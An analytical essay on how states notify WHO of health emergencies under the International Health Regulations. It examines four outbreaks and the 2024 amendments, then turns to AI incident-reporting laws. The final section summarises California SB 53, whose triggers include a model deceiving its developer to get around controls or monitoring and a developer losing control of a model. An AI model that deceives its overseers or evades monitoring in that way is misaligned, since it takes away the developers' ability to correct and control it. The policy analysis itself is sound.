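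Of the explanations, fear of political and commercial consequences has the most direct testimony behind it, including the clearance procedures and the committee's "high threshold". The reply times are ambiguous evidence. In 2007 and 2008 the median state answered WHO's questions in less than a day, so most focal points could find the facts and get permission to share them once WHO had asked. A few took so long that the average was several days. In the Americas in 2018, more than half the replies took over 48 hours. A government risks much less by confirming what is already in the newspapers than by breaking the news itself, so quick replies do not show that it would have come forward unasked.

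Anema and colleagues offer a third explanation, that vague criteria may have led states to report too little. A ministry that would rather not notify can always answer that the number of cases was not "large". The drafters left the criteria vague on purpose, and people assumed that states would report too much as a result. The annex is also easy to misread. The introduction to Anema and colleagues' own paper wrongly lists cholera, plague and yellow fever among the diseases that states must always notify.

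They did not test this idea, and the false alarms in the Geneva survey are evidence against its simplest version. Vagueness alone seems to make officials more likely to answer "yes". It would reduce notifications only where somebody had a reason to prefer "no", so this idea complements the political explanation more than it competes with it.

That may also reconcile the Ottawa paper, which identifies the wording as a possible cause, with the Geneva paper, which points to barriers within countries. A government under pressure needs both a motive to stay silent and a text that allows it. Two WHO officials, Helge Hollmeyer and Maxwell Hardiman, co-authored both papers.

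The wording of Annex 2 cannot explain all the variation in the records. The four criteria did not change between 2007 and 2020, but the share of events that states were the first to raise went up, down and up again. States in every region used the same text, yet those in Europe answered WHO's questions much faster than those in the Americas. Such differences must come from surveillance, politics, or the way WHO keeps its records.

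### What evidence could separate the explanations

If vague criteria make notification unreliable, states should notify the always-notifiable diseases more reliably than events that depend on the four criteria, because those diseases leave a ministry almost no discretion. The many influenza notifications from the Western Pacific fit that prediction. But better surveillance would produce the same pattern, since focal points have their best data on new influenza subtypes.

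National files would be more useful than another survey. For a sample of events that WHO first learned about elsewhere, an investigator would need to know when local staff noticed the event, when the focal point heard, how it answered the four criteria, and when it asked for and received clearance. Each explanation would leave a different trail:

| What the file shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
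| The focal point first heard of the event from WHO or the press | Weak surveillance or slow communication inside the country |
| The focal point found that two criteria were met, but the notification went out late or never | Clearance procedures or political cost |
| The focal point found fewer than two criteria met, but outside assessors with the same facts found two or more | Vague wording, or a convenient reading of it |

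The investigator could compare countries that have more or less to lose from reporting an outbreak, to see whether officials are confused by the instrument or read it in the way that suits them. If officials misjudge dengue outbreaks equally often in places with and without a tourist industry, the wording is probably the cause. If the mistakes are concentrated where tourism matters and nearly all are decisions not to notify, motive is the better explanation.

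WHO could also test whether numerical thresholds for particular diseases, which half the focal points in the Ottawa survey wanted, increase notifications. It could introduce them for one disease at a time, or in randomly chosen countries first, and see whether notifications rose compared with diseases or countries still under the old wording. A rise would show that countries had been reporting less because the old wording left them discretion, while no change would point to obstacles that better drafting cannot remove.

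Confidential consultations under Article 8 offer a clue that is easier to obtain. If a country consulted WHO often but notified few events, that would suggest honest uncertainty about the criteria. If it rarely did either while its outbreaks kept appearing in the press, that would suggest that its focal point does not know about them or is not free to discuss them.

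## Four emergencies that tested the instrument

Few health ministries would let outsiders see such files, but governments, journalists and official inquiries have published enough about some large emergencies to show roughly who knew what on which day. The four cases below cover all three boxes of the flow chart.

The four emergencies were a new influenza virus, a nuclear accident, an unexplained pneumonia and Ebola. The 1969 Regulations would not have required a report of any of them, because none was on the old list of three diseases. The wider duty therefore made a legal difference each time, but its practical effect depended on when each government had enough facts to notify and what it did then.

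### H1N1 influenza, 2009

In March and early April 2009, an unusual number of people in La Gloria, a small town in the Mexican state of Veracruz, came down with fever and coughs. WHO's regional office saw the story in the local media and asked about it, and on 12 April Mexico reported the outbreak under the Regulations. Nobody had identified a new virus yet, so the report belonged in the third box, for events of unknown cause. The outbreak could reasonably be judged both serious and unusual, because a flu-like illness was spreading widely in a small place late in the season.

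The always-notifiable route applied a few days later in California. A ten-year-old boy in San Diego County had fallen ill on 30 March, and on 15 April the CDC found that he had a swine influenza virus with a combination of genes not previously reported. On 17 April it found the same virus in a nine-year-old girl in the next county. Neither child had been near pigs and nothing connected the two cases, so the virus was probably already spreading from person to person. According to the CDC's timeline, the United States notified WHO on 18 April.

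Without the list, an official could easily have hesitated to notify. On 15 April the only known case was a child who had recovered from a mild illness. The virus was clearly unusual, but any argument that the event was serious or could spread internationally would have depended on what the virus might do later. A new influenza subtype is always notifiable, so nobody had to make that argument.

The word "subtype" could have given a government a reason not to notify. Other H1N1 viruses had circulated in people for decades, so on a literal reading the strain was new but the subtype was not. Annex 2 leaves the definition of a case to WHO, and neither government used the wording to justify not notifying.

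The United States could have notified as soon as it had the boy's result, but it took three days. That was longer than the 24 hours in the rule, but short compared with the weeks in which the virus had spread unnoticed. Detection also depended partly on luck, because both children's swabs came from research or surveillance projects, and a doctor treating an ordinary case of mild flu would not normally have sent the virus for typing. Nearly all the delay came from detection, and nothing suggests that either government decided to keep quiet.

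On 23 April laboratories found the same virus in samples from severely ill patients in Mexico, and two days later the Director-General declared the first PHEIC. In the Institute of Medicine's *Infectious Disease Movement in a Borderless World* (2010), David Heymann, a co-author of the London study and a former senior WHO official, called the response the first full application of the new rules. Other countries reacted much as they had to India in 1994. Cuba and Argentina suspended flights from Mexico, and several governments banned pork imports, although people do not catch influenza by eating pork.

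### The Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011

On the afternoon of 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power needed to cool the reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast. The government declared a nuclear emergency that evening and told people living within three kilometres to leave. The next afternoon, hydrogen exploded in one of the reactor buildings, and the government widened the evacuation zone to 20 kilometres.

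Radiation is on neither of Annex 2's lists, so the accident belonged in the third box. There were no patients with radiation injuries on the first evening, but the event already counted as serious because its potential impact was high and the tsunami was slowing the response. The loss of cooling at several reactors at once was also clearly unusual. Japan could therefore answer yes to two of the instrument's questions within hours of the tsunami.

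The other two criteria were met soon after. Once a reactor building had exploded, wind and sea currents could carry radioactive material abroad. Governments had restricted food imports after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, and that precedent is enough to answer yes on the risk of trade restrictions.

Japan also had a duty to report under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted a few months after Chernobyl. The convention requires a country to promptly tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), or the states at risk directly, about an accident that may spread significant radiation across borders. Under Article 6 of the IHR, WHO may have to alert the IAEA, but after the Fukushima accident, Japan's nuclear regulator was passing information directly to the IAEA on the first day.

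Japan also notified WHO, and Fearnley and Li count the accident among the notifications from the Western Pacific. Public accounts are much less precise about when Japan sent that notification than about when the reactors failed, so it is hard to tell whether the health channel was as fast as the nuclear one. The timing hardly mattered for raising the alarm, because television stations around the world showed the explosion. The notification was more useful afterwards, when health ministries needed advice on food, drinking water and travellers.

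A smaller radiation accident without television coverage would be a much harder test of the instrument, because few focal points in the Ottawa survey had access to data on such events.

The notification was quick, but it did not guarantee full information. The plant's operator, TEPCO, did not publicly acknowledge until May that reactor cores had melted. In 2016 a panel commissioned by TEPCO found that the company's president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown". Article 6 obliges a state to keep WHO informed after a notification, but the state can only pass on what the operator tells it or what its own inspectors find.

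WHO never declared a PHEIC over Fukushima, but a ministry assessing the event in March 2011 would have been right to answer yes to the fourth criterion, which covers the risk of international travel or trade restrictions. By Japan's count, 55 countries and regions restricted imports of Japanese food, and the European Union lifted the last of its restrictions only in 2023.

### The Wuhan pneumonia cluster, 2019

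The first known COVID-19 patients fell ill in Wuhan in early December 2019. Doctors began to see a pattern in the last week of the month, and on 27 December a hospital reported several cases of unexplained pneumonia to the local disease control office. On 30 December the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about the illness, and the notices leaked online within hours.

In a statement on its website on 31 December, the commission reported 27 patients, seven of them seriously ill, and linked many of them to a seafood market. It said investigators had found no clear evidence of spread between people and no infected health workers.

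Those few lines were enough to require notification under Annex 2. The cluster was serious, because 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia, seven of them severe, are many for one city district and its market. It was unusual because nobody knew the cause. Officials could have answered yes on both criteria without knowing that the virus was new or that it passed between people, even if they accepted every reassurance in the statement.

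WHO learned of the cluster from public sources rather than through a notification. According to the timeline WHO published in June 2020, its office in China found the statement on the commission's website on 31 December. The same day, WHO's monitoring system picked up a post about the cluster on ProMED, an outbreak mailing list. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, by which time there were 44 patients, 11 of them severely ill. The Regulations require a first reply within 24 hours.

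Whether China also missed the notification deadline depends on how one counts. The National Health Commission, the ministry that serves as China's focal point, knew about the cluster by the early hours of 31 December, when it sent a team to Wuhan. Allowing 48 hours to assess the event and another 24 to notify WHO puts the deadline early on 3 January. China's reply that day came at about the deadline on the most generous reading, which treats an answer to WHO's question as a notification and allows two full days to assess an event that met two criteria on its face.

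China's government has consistently said it acted openly and without delay. Its white paper of June 2020, *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*, says it updated WHO and other countries regularly from 3 January. The public statement of 31 December supports part of this account, since a government trying to hide the cluster altogether would not have put it on a website. But the statement doesn't show that China told WHO on its own initiative. In its first timeline, in April 2020, WHO said only that the Wuhan commission had "reported" the cluster. Many readers took this to mean a report to WHO, an impression WHO corrected in the June version.

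Two inquiries examined these weeks. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up under the former heads of government Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, reported in May 2021. It found that Wuhan's doctors had quickly spotted the unusual pneumonia, but that the formal procedures for notification and for declaring an emergency were much too slow. It thought the outbreak had probably met the definition of a PHEIC by 22 January, when WHO's emergency committee first met. The Director-General declared one on 30 January. In an earlier progress report, the panel also said that Chinese authorities could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January.

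The IHR Review Committee on COVID-19, chaired by Lothar Wieler, then head of Germany's public health institute, also reported in 2021. It considered most of the Regulations sound and blamed poor application more than the text. It treated late notification as a general problem, because states that report early have much to fear from other countries and little to gain. Neither inquiry ruled on whether China had broken Article 6.

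Doctors took about three weeks to recognise the cluster, which is not surprising for a winter illness that resembles ordinary pneumonia. Applying the test should have taken minutes. Somebody may also have decided not to tell WHO, and the evidence for that is stronger for January than for December. On 3 January police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the illness. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome for about a week before a team in Shanghai released it on 11 January. The authorities did not confirm spread between people until 20 January.

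These facts show that officials held back important information after WHO knew about the cluster. They fit a deliberate decision in late December not to notify, but a slow chain of approval could have caused the same three-day delay. An investigator would need the National Health Commission's messages from 30 December to 3 January to tell which happened.

### Ebola in Congo and Uganda, 2026

Ebola is on the list of diseases that trigger an assessment, so its appearance alone does not oblige a state to notify. In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda confirmed an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the one behind most earlier Ebola outbreaks. Bundibugyo virus had no approved vaccine or specific treatment. By 17 November WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths, in 67 health zones across eight provinces.

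The timeline below combines the Associated Press chronology *The Ebola outbreak started weeks ago, officials say* (Magome, 2026), the first WHO outbreak bulletin (WHO, 2026), and Uganda's own review, *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–27 April | A health worker dies in Bunia, capital of the DRC's Ituri province, after fever and bleeding (accounts differ on the day) |
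| 30 April | Field tests in Bunia for the common type of Ebola come back negative |
| 5 May | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness with high mortality in Mongbwalu, a mining town where four health workers have died within four days |
| 8 May | An infected traveller crosses from the DRC into Uganda |
| 11 May | A Congolese man with severe symptoms enters a private hospital in Kampala, Uganda's capital |
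| 13 May | A rapid response team investigates in Ituri |
| 14 May | The man in Kampala dies, and a community leader alerts Uganda's health ministry |
| 15 May | The national laboratory in Kinshasa confirms Bundibugyo virus in eight of 13 samples, and both countries declare outbreaks |
| 16–17 May | WHO's Director-General determines that the event is a PHEIC |

On 5 May nobody knew that the illness was Ebola. An official could have used the third box because the cause was unknown, or the second because the symptoms suggested Ebola. Both lead to the four criteria. Annex 2 lists infections among health staff as an example of a serious event, and there were already local reports of about 50 deaths. An unknown cause makes an event unusual, so the DRC had two yes answers ten days before the laboratory identified the virus. A busy mining area near the Ugandan border also made it reasonable to suspect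 international spread, and earlier Ebola outbreaks had led to travel restrictions.

If the national ministry knew of the deaths on 5 May, as WHO did, the 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification ended on 8 May, the day the first known infected traveller reached Uganda.

#### A negative test that reassured people

The laboratory in Bunia used test cartridges that detect only the Zaire type of Ebola, which caused most earlier outbreaks in the DRC. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, director of the country's National Institute for Biomedical Research, told Reuters in a report carried by MyJoyOnline that the laboratory set the samples aside when the results came back negative. "The reflex should have been to contact Kinshasa", he said. The samples later reached Kinshasa at 17°C instead of 4°C, and in quantities so small that they limited the number of tests the institute could run. According to Health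 Policy Watch's *Ebola outbreak is a deadly regional threat*, samples from the area had to travel 1,700 kilometres.

Under Annex 2, the negative result should have been a reason to notify. If people are dying of something that looks like Ebola and the standard Ebola test is negative, the cause is unknown. Staff used to disease lists may instead take a negative test to mean there is nothing to report.

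WHO and the two governments also waited for confirmation before announcing the outbreak publicly. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports that WHO officials heard of a suspected outbreak on 5 May and announced it on 15 May, after the tests. Waiting to announce an outbreak is defensible because a false alarm about Ebola does real harm, but that risk doesn't justify delaying a notification, which stays confidential at first.

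#### Whether anyone notified WHO in time

The public record does not give the date of either country's formal notification. In the bulletin that reported the Director-General's determination, WHO listed among its tasks "following up" with both focal points "on the official IHR notification". The notifications may not have arrived, or WHO may have wanted more details about notifications it already had. If they had not arrived, WHO declared an emergency before the affected states had completed the step that is supposed to start the process.

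There is little sign of concealment. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Director-General thanked both governments for their "frankness". Such thanks are probably routine diplomacy, but WHO learned of the deaths on 5 May and sent a team to help investigate, as the Director-General told a WHO (2026) briefing ten days later. A formal notification on 8 May would have added little to what WHO already knew.

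A notification by the DRC might have mattered more to Uganda, whose first warning came from a community leader in Kampala who was originally from the DRC. Kayiwa and colleagues list limited sharing of surveillance information between the two countries among the weaknesses in detection. Uganda would not have received the notification automatically, because WHO usually needs the notifying state's consent to share it until the disease has crossed a border. But the notification would have obliged the two sides to discuss the event formally while the virus was spreading toward Uganda.

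Uganda's own performance looks better. Its review used the "7-1-7" target, under which a country should detect an outbreak within seven days, notify within one and complete its first response within another seven. Uganda detected the outbreak in six days, notified in less than one and completed its first response in two. "Notification" here means telling the responsible public health authority, so the figure doesn't show when WHO heard. The review also came from a workshop where staff of the health ministry and its partners assessed their own work, though it did record unflattering details, such as a border post that did no routine screening after 6 p.m. and health workers who did not suspect Ebola because the patients lacked the classic bleeding.

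#### How late the detection was

The outbreak went undetected for much longer than the "critical four-week detection gap" that WHO's bulletin describes between the first patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation. The bulletin's own dates for these, 25 April and 14 May, are only 19 days apart. But the first known patient was a health worker, who had presumably caught the virus from somebody else, and WHO officials said in August that genetic sequencing put the start of the outbreak in February, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared* (2026). Doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid.

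The virus had been spreading for about two months before anyone had a cluster to assess, and no wording of Annex 2 could have shortened that period. Armed conflict kept surveillance teams out of parts of Ituri, and aid workers blamed cuts in foreign funding for weakening the clinics that remained. The instrument could have saved at most the time between 30 April and 15 May.

In *Signal integration challenges in African epidemic intelligence*, Zabré (2026), of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, instead blames the failure to combine warning signs quickly enough. He argues that existing systems had already captured many of them, including deaths among health workers, deaths in the community and heavy cross-border traffic. He promotes his own data framework in the article, but he has not yet validated it and does not claim that it would have caught this outbreak sooner. His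 argument is persuasive for the ten days after 5 May. It fits February and March less well, because a doctor who diagnosed malaria then had no reason to send a warning to any system.

Under the two-of-four rule, the deaths of four health workers and the lack of a known cause together require a notification, even though they do not prove an Ebola outbreak. The delay after 5 May therefore looks like a failure to apply the test to an unidentified disease, in addition to a much longer failure to detect the outbreak.

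### Why famous cases mislead

These four events are famous because they became very large or because the world watched them on television, so they are a poor sample. Histories like these will tend to understate concealment, because an outbreak that a government conceals and that then dies out leaves no inquiry or timeline. They may also make the instrument look worse than it is, because an event that a state notifies early and contains soon drops out of the news.

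On 2 May 2026 WHO received a notification of severe respiratory illness on the cruise ship *Hondius*. The cause turned out to be Andes hantavirus, which can pass between people. WHO's *Hantavirus outbreak linked to cruise ship travel, Multi-locations* (2026) reports 13 cases and three deaths by early July, with every contact completing 42 days of follow-up without further spread. The notification described the illness by its symptoms, as officials in the DRC could have done three days later. The ship's closed setting made the cluster far easier to notice than one in Ituri, so comparing the two sets of officials would be unfair.

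A less selective sample gives some idea of where delays usually arise. Kayiwa and colleagues cite a review of 41 public health events in five countries, in which 54% met the seven-day target for detection and 71% met the one-day target for notification. Detection missed its target more often than notification did, and it was also detection that failed in the H1N1 and Ebola cases. But these notifications, too, went to authorities inside the country, and a minister's fear of trade restrictions matters less there than when the country notifies WHO.

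Somebody eventually recorded all 41 of those events. A larger sample or a more careful reconstruction would still miss events that a district doctor never recognised, or that a ministry recognised and kept secret.

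## Proposals to rewrite Annex 2 and the changes adopted in 2024

Governments reopened the Regulations because of COVID-19, and the changes they proposed are evidence of what they thought was wrong with notification. In May 2022 the World Health Assembly asked a working group to negotiate amendments. Sixteen states sent proposals, four of them on behalf of regional groups such as the European Union. *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)* (Phelan and Gostin, 2025) reports that there were more than 300 proposed amendments and that a new Review Committee, of which Gostin was a member, had four months to examine them. WHO's *Reference document* contains the proposals alongside the committee's February 2023 advice.

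Most of the proposals on notification were meant to produce earlier or more frequent reports, although the accuracy tests had found many false alarms and few missed events. After COVID-19, governments evidently worried more about late warnings than about needless ones.

### Deadlines for assessing and consulting

The 48-hour limit on assessing an event appears only in Annex 1, as an ability that states must develop. Several states wanted Article 6 to directly require assessment within 48 hours of the focal point receiving the relevant information.

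The committee liked the idea and said it would make "a crucial obligation" clearer. Its main reservation was about when the 48 hours should start. The duty to assess belongs to the whole state, and the focal point only passes messages to WHO, so an assessment need not wait until the focal point has heard. Many focal points hear of events late, so if the 48 hours started with them, a report could sit in an agriculture ministry for a week before the period even began. But if it started with the first report from a district, a country with poor communications could miss the deadline before anyone in the capital knew of the event. The committee added that a state which missed the deadline should still finish its assessment as quickly as possible.

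The committee did not warn that a deadline might make officials rush. A hasty, unnecessary notification would do limited harm, because the state could correct it in confidence. A hasty decision not to notify would be worse, because the annex sets no date for reassessing the event.

Some proposals would have added genetic sequences and epidemiological, clinical and microbial data to the information states should send after notifying. The committee thought that sharing sequences was generally appropriate if a state had them, but warned that the other additions might increase the burden of reporting and make it less feasible. Another proposal would have required states to hand over samples within a fixed number of hours, but its sponsor had left the number blank. The committee called a fixed deadline impractical and preferred "as soon as possible".

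Another proposal would have required a state to consult WHO under Article 8 within 72 hours if it had too little information to complete the decision instrument. A ministry could then no longer have stayed silent on the grounds that it did not yet know enough. But the committee feared that states would end up telling WHO less. It knew of cases in which a state had enough information, found only one of the four criteria met, and considered consulting WHO anyway. A compulsory procedure limited to events with missing information might discourage such voluntary contact. The committee therefore suggested replacing "may" with "should" and dropping the rest of the proposal. It also observed that states seldom explicitly use Article 8, so there was little voluntary contact to discourage.

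### Brazil's seventeen questions

Brazil proposed replacing the four criteria altogether. Its model had 17 questions in four areas:

| Area | Questions |
|---|---|
| Geographical spread | Has more than one country already notified the event? Has more than one unit of the national health system flagged it? Is it the subject of a national or international alert? Could it spread nationally or internationally? |
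| Characteristics of the event | Is it unexpected or unusual? Is it the return of an eradicated disease? Has the pattern of illness changed? Is it highly pathogenic, virulent and transmissible? Is its public health impact serious? |
| Health care | Does it impair health services, for instance because no treatment exists? Have treatment or hospital admissions risen significantly? Does it affect health workers? |
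| Social and economic effects | Does it affect vulnerable people? Does it cause fear, stigma or social grievance? Does it affect social interaction? Does it harm local tourism or the economy? Does it pose a significant risk to international travel or trade? |

Each yes was worth one point, and the total determined what the state should do. With 5 points or fewer, it would keep monitoring the event internally. A score of 5 to 11 meant that the event might spread between countries, and a score above 11 meant that it was a potential PHEIC. In both cases, the state should notify WHO. The draft therefore gave contradictory instructions for a score of exactly 5, which was the only boundary that affected notification.

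The committee appreciated the wish for an objective method and thought a few of the questions, such as the one on hospital admissions, might be useful additions. But it advised against the scoring system, because adding up points would remove the "qualitative weighting" of each answer. It was also concerned that the model would make the instrument less sensitive. In its example, an event that is unexpected, shows a changed pattern of illness, is serious and could spread internationally would score only four, so the state would not notify WHO, even though the event meets three of the four criteria under the existing rule.

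The committee also saw a risk of delay, since officials may not know an event's social and economic effects when they decide. Several of Brazil's questions concern harm that appears only after a disease has spread, such as fuller hospitals or lost tourism, so the score would tend to be lowest at the start, when a warning is most useful. The facts that Wuhan's health commission published on 31 December 2019 support a firm yes to only three of the 17 questions, because several health offices had flagged the cluster and it was unusual and serious. A cautious official could have added points for a risk of spread or a lack of treatment, but one who accepted the commission's reassurances would have continued monitoring, even though two yes answers were enough to require notification under Annex 2.

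Equal weights could also produce false alarms. An ordinary influenza season might score six if it spread across the country, several health offices flagged it, hospital admissions rose, staff fell ill, older people were at risk and schools closed.

In a long questionnaire, an honest mistake on one question changes the total by only one point, whereas a mistake on one of the four criteria can easily reverse the decision. This advantage is smaller if an official is looking for reasons not to notify, because the mistakes will then all lower the score. The 17 questions were also no more precise than the old ones, and included "Is the public health impact of the event serious?"

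The committee said Brazil's model was harder to assess because Brazil gave no detailed rationale for it. Still, the proposal suggests that Brazil, which has long experience with the instrument, found the four criteria too subjective.

The committee had a similar objection to proposals that WHO develop early-warning criteria for judging events. It considered flexibility essential and warned that fixed criteria could create an "inflexible and context insensitive framework".

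### Clusters without a name

Another proposal kept the flow chart but added two entries to the box of always-notifiable diseases, which already listed SARS: clusters of severe acute pneumonia of unknown cause, and clusters of other severe infections "in which human to human transmission cannot be ruled out". A state would have had to notify either without applying the four criteria.

Unlike the rest of the box, these entries describe a pattern of illness that a doctor can recognise before anyone has identified the cause. In this they resemble the syndromes WHO tried out in the 1990s. The committee called the pneumonia entry useful in the light of COVID-19. It thought the other was too broad and prejudged an assessment that states had to carry out anyway.

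### What the Assembly changed

The Assembly adopted the amendments by consensus on 1 June 2024. The marked-up text that WHO sent to governments shows how little of Article 6 and Annex 2 changed:

| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6: duty to assess events with Annex 2 | No time limit | Unchanged |
| Article 6: duty to notify | Within 24 hours of the assessment | Unchanged |
| Article 6: bodies that WHO must alert | The International Atomic Energy Agency | Also other competent intergovernmental organisations, as appropriate |
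| Article 6: information after notification | Case definitions, laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and so on | Unchanged, with no mention of genetic sequences |
| Annex 2: always-notifiable diseases | Polio caused by wild-type virus | Polio, without that restriction |
| Annex 2: always-notifiable diseases | Smallpox, SARS, new influenza subtypes | Unchanged |
| Annex 2: assessment-trigger diseases | Cholera, Ebola and others | Unchanged |
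| Annex 2: any other event | Events of unknown cause | Specific mention of severe respiratory clusters |
| Annex 2: the four criteria and the rule of two | Any two require notification | Unchanged |

Annex 2 now names "clusters of cases of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause". But the Assembly put them in the box for other events, so under the text in WHO's record of the resolution they "shall lead to utilization of the algorithm". The state must assess such a cluster, but it must notify WHO only if the cluster meets two criteria. The Assembly was more cautious than its expert advisers, who had not objected to making pneumonia clusters automatically notifiable. Phelan and Gostin conclude that the amendment does not substantively change states' obligations but underlines the urgency of assessing such clusters.

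In practice the two duties differ little. An unknown cause is one of the annex's own examples of an unusual event, and a cluster of severe illness will often count as serious. The assessment still lets officials leave out, say, three cases of pneumonia in a nursing home in January whose cause doctors may never find. It also leaves a reluctant ministry some room to argue that a cluster is not serious. The word "novel" prevents a government that has just identified a new virus from claiming that the entry no longer applies.

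The polio change has a larger effect on the number of cases that states must always notify. By 17 September 2025, countries had reported 28 cases of wild polio that year and 143 cases caused by circulating strains derived from oral vaccine, according to WHO's *Africa* (2025), a statement from its emergency committee on polio. Including the vaccine-derived cases makes the total about six times as large. WHO was already counting them, so the amendment probably expands states' legal duty more than WHO's knowledge of cases.

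The new sentence on other organisations lets WHO pass a notification to bodies such as the World Organisation for Animal Health, which could help with events that begin in animals or food. Phelan and Gostin point out that the sharing goes only one way. If the animal health body hears of an outbreak first, the Regulations do not require it to tell WHO.

Outside Article 6, the Assembly followed the committee's advice on consultation by changing "may" to "should". It added that consultation should take place "in a timely manner", without setting a number of hours. It also changed "may" to "should" in the provision on governments that refuse WHO's help. WHO should now share what it knows with other states if the risk is great enough, which gives governments slightly less to gain from staying silent.

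The amendments did less to address the fear of trade and travel restrictions. The Review Committee had recommended changing the incentives so that states would lose less by reporting early. When South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries responded with travel bans. WHO's recommendations must now take account of the need to keep health workers and essential supplies moving, but they remain non-binding. Phelan and Gostin list travel restrictions, and their effect on timely notification, among the remaining gaps. The Assembly also created a committee of all States Parties to support implementation, but it cannot punish a state that notifies late.

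### Where the new text applies

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 States Parties at the time. The United States had rejected them in July. By December 2025 they had still not taken effect for thirteen states, including Italy and Brazil. The Assembly had not adopted Brazil's own model.

Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia were on a slower timetable because they had rejected a 2022 amendment that shortened the waiting period. The new text took effect for them on 19 September 2026 unless they had rejected it by 19 March. States still under the older version use the same four criteria and have the same 24 hours to notify.

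There is little evidence yet of how states use the new wording. The polio committee met under the amended Regulations on 1 October 2025, noted the broader duty to notify polio, and concluded that polio was not a "pandemic emergency", a new and higher level of alert. The notification of severe respiratory illness on the cruise ship *Hondius* in May 2026 fits the new entry on respiratory clusters, but the old wording also covered that event, so the notification is not evidence that the amendment made a difference. A draft of the resolution published by WHO provides for a review, at the Eightieth World Health Assembly due in 2027, of how the Regulations are working.

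### Reasons to name more events and set numbers

Governments have less room to dispute whether they must report an event when Annex 2 names it, as with the new influenza virus of 2009. Numerical thresholds could also reduce disputes over common diseases such as dengue, which officials in the Geneva survey disagreed about.

WHO's old objection that lists go out of date applies less to an entry that describes a pattern, such as "severe pneumonia of unknown cause", because the entry also covers new viruses. The rejected entry on other severe infections would have covered the deaths of health workers in Mongbwalu in May 2026. The two-of-four rule covered them too, but an automatic entry would have removed the need to weigh the criteria first.

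Brazil's scoring threshold could excuse a state from notifying an event that the present rule covers, but the committee's objection to the score does not apply to a threshold that only adds notifiable events. For example, three linked patients with severe pneumonia and negative standard tests might always require notification, while officials would still apply the four criteria to anything smaller. Such a rule could not make the instrument less sensitive on paper, because events that are already notifiable would remain so.

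### Reasons to leave the test open

Governments tend to name the danger they have just experienced. The 2024 text singles out respiratory disease because of COVID-19, but WHO later declared emergencies over mpox in August 2024 and Ebola in May 2026, neither of which is mainly a respiratory disease. If health workers come to treat the named patterns as the ones that matter, they may pay less attention to others, including poisonings and radiation accidents. The response to the negative Ebola test in Bunia showed how a familiar name can mislead.

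An entry wide enough to avoid that problem would cover many minor events. Doctors often cannot rule out transmission between people in the first days of an outbreak, so the rejected entry could have required states to notify ordinary hospital infections and clusters of meningitis. A one-way threshold has the same weakness, because it cannot reduce false alarms and will probably add to them if it is low enough to catch a new disease early. Officials may also treat the number as an excuse to stop looking at events that fall just below it, whatever the text says.

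Changing the annex is also slow. More than three years passed between the Assembly's decision to negotiate and the date the new text took effect. Detailed thresholds would be easier to correct in WHO's guidance, to which the committee referred states that wanted criteria for assessing risk. Annex 2 already leaves the case definitions for always-notifiable diseases to WHO. However, guidance does not bind reluctant governments, and binding them is the main reason for wanting thresholds.

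Automatic notification would not remove the fear of restrictions either. Plague was on the list in 1994, and India still lost trade and tourism after reporting it. Automatic notification might reduce the stigma a little, since people could infer less about how worried a government is from a report that every country must send.

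## What AI laws and company commitments require to be reported

Legislators who write reporting rules for AI face the same choice between listing specific events and using open-ended criteria. Under the IHR, states report to WHO, but a company is usually the first to learn what a new AI model can do, so AI needs one rule requiring companies to report to a government and another requiring that government to report to other countries. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to report to them, but governments have done much less to require reports to each other.

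A hypothetical case helps to compare the rules. Testers at an AI company discover that an unreleased model can name the author of almost any anonymous paragraph. Nobody trained it to do this or expected that it could, and nobody has been harmed. But if the model leaked, informants and dissidents in many countries would be in danger. This ability is a capability surprise, meaning one that the developer or a government had not expected an AI system to have at that time.

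### Four triggers in California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

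- Somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

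Under SB 53, deception by a model is the only incident that developers must report before anyone has been harmed, and they need not report it if it happened in a test designed to provoke it. If someone stole the weights of the most capable model in the world, the law would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was hurt.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" narrows the duty further. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. (A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gave the threshold as more than 100 deaths.) The model must also either give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the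 control of its developer or user. As written, the definition leaves out a danger that nobody foresaw, though a court might interpret "foreseeable" broadly.

This fits poorly with the law's stated purpose. In its findings, the legislature justifies incident reports partly as a way for the government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge". But under the law, a new capability counts as an incident only once it has done damage or the model has deceived its developer.

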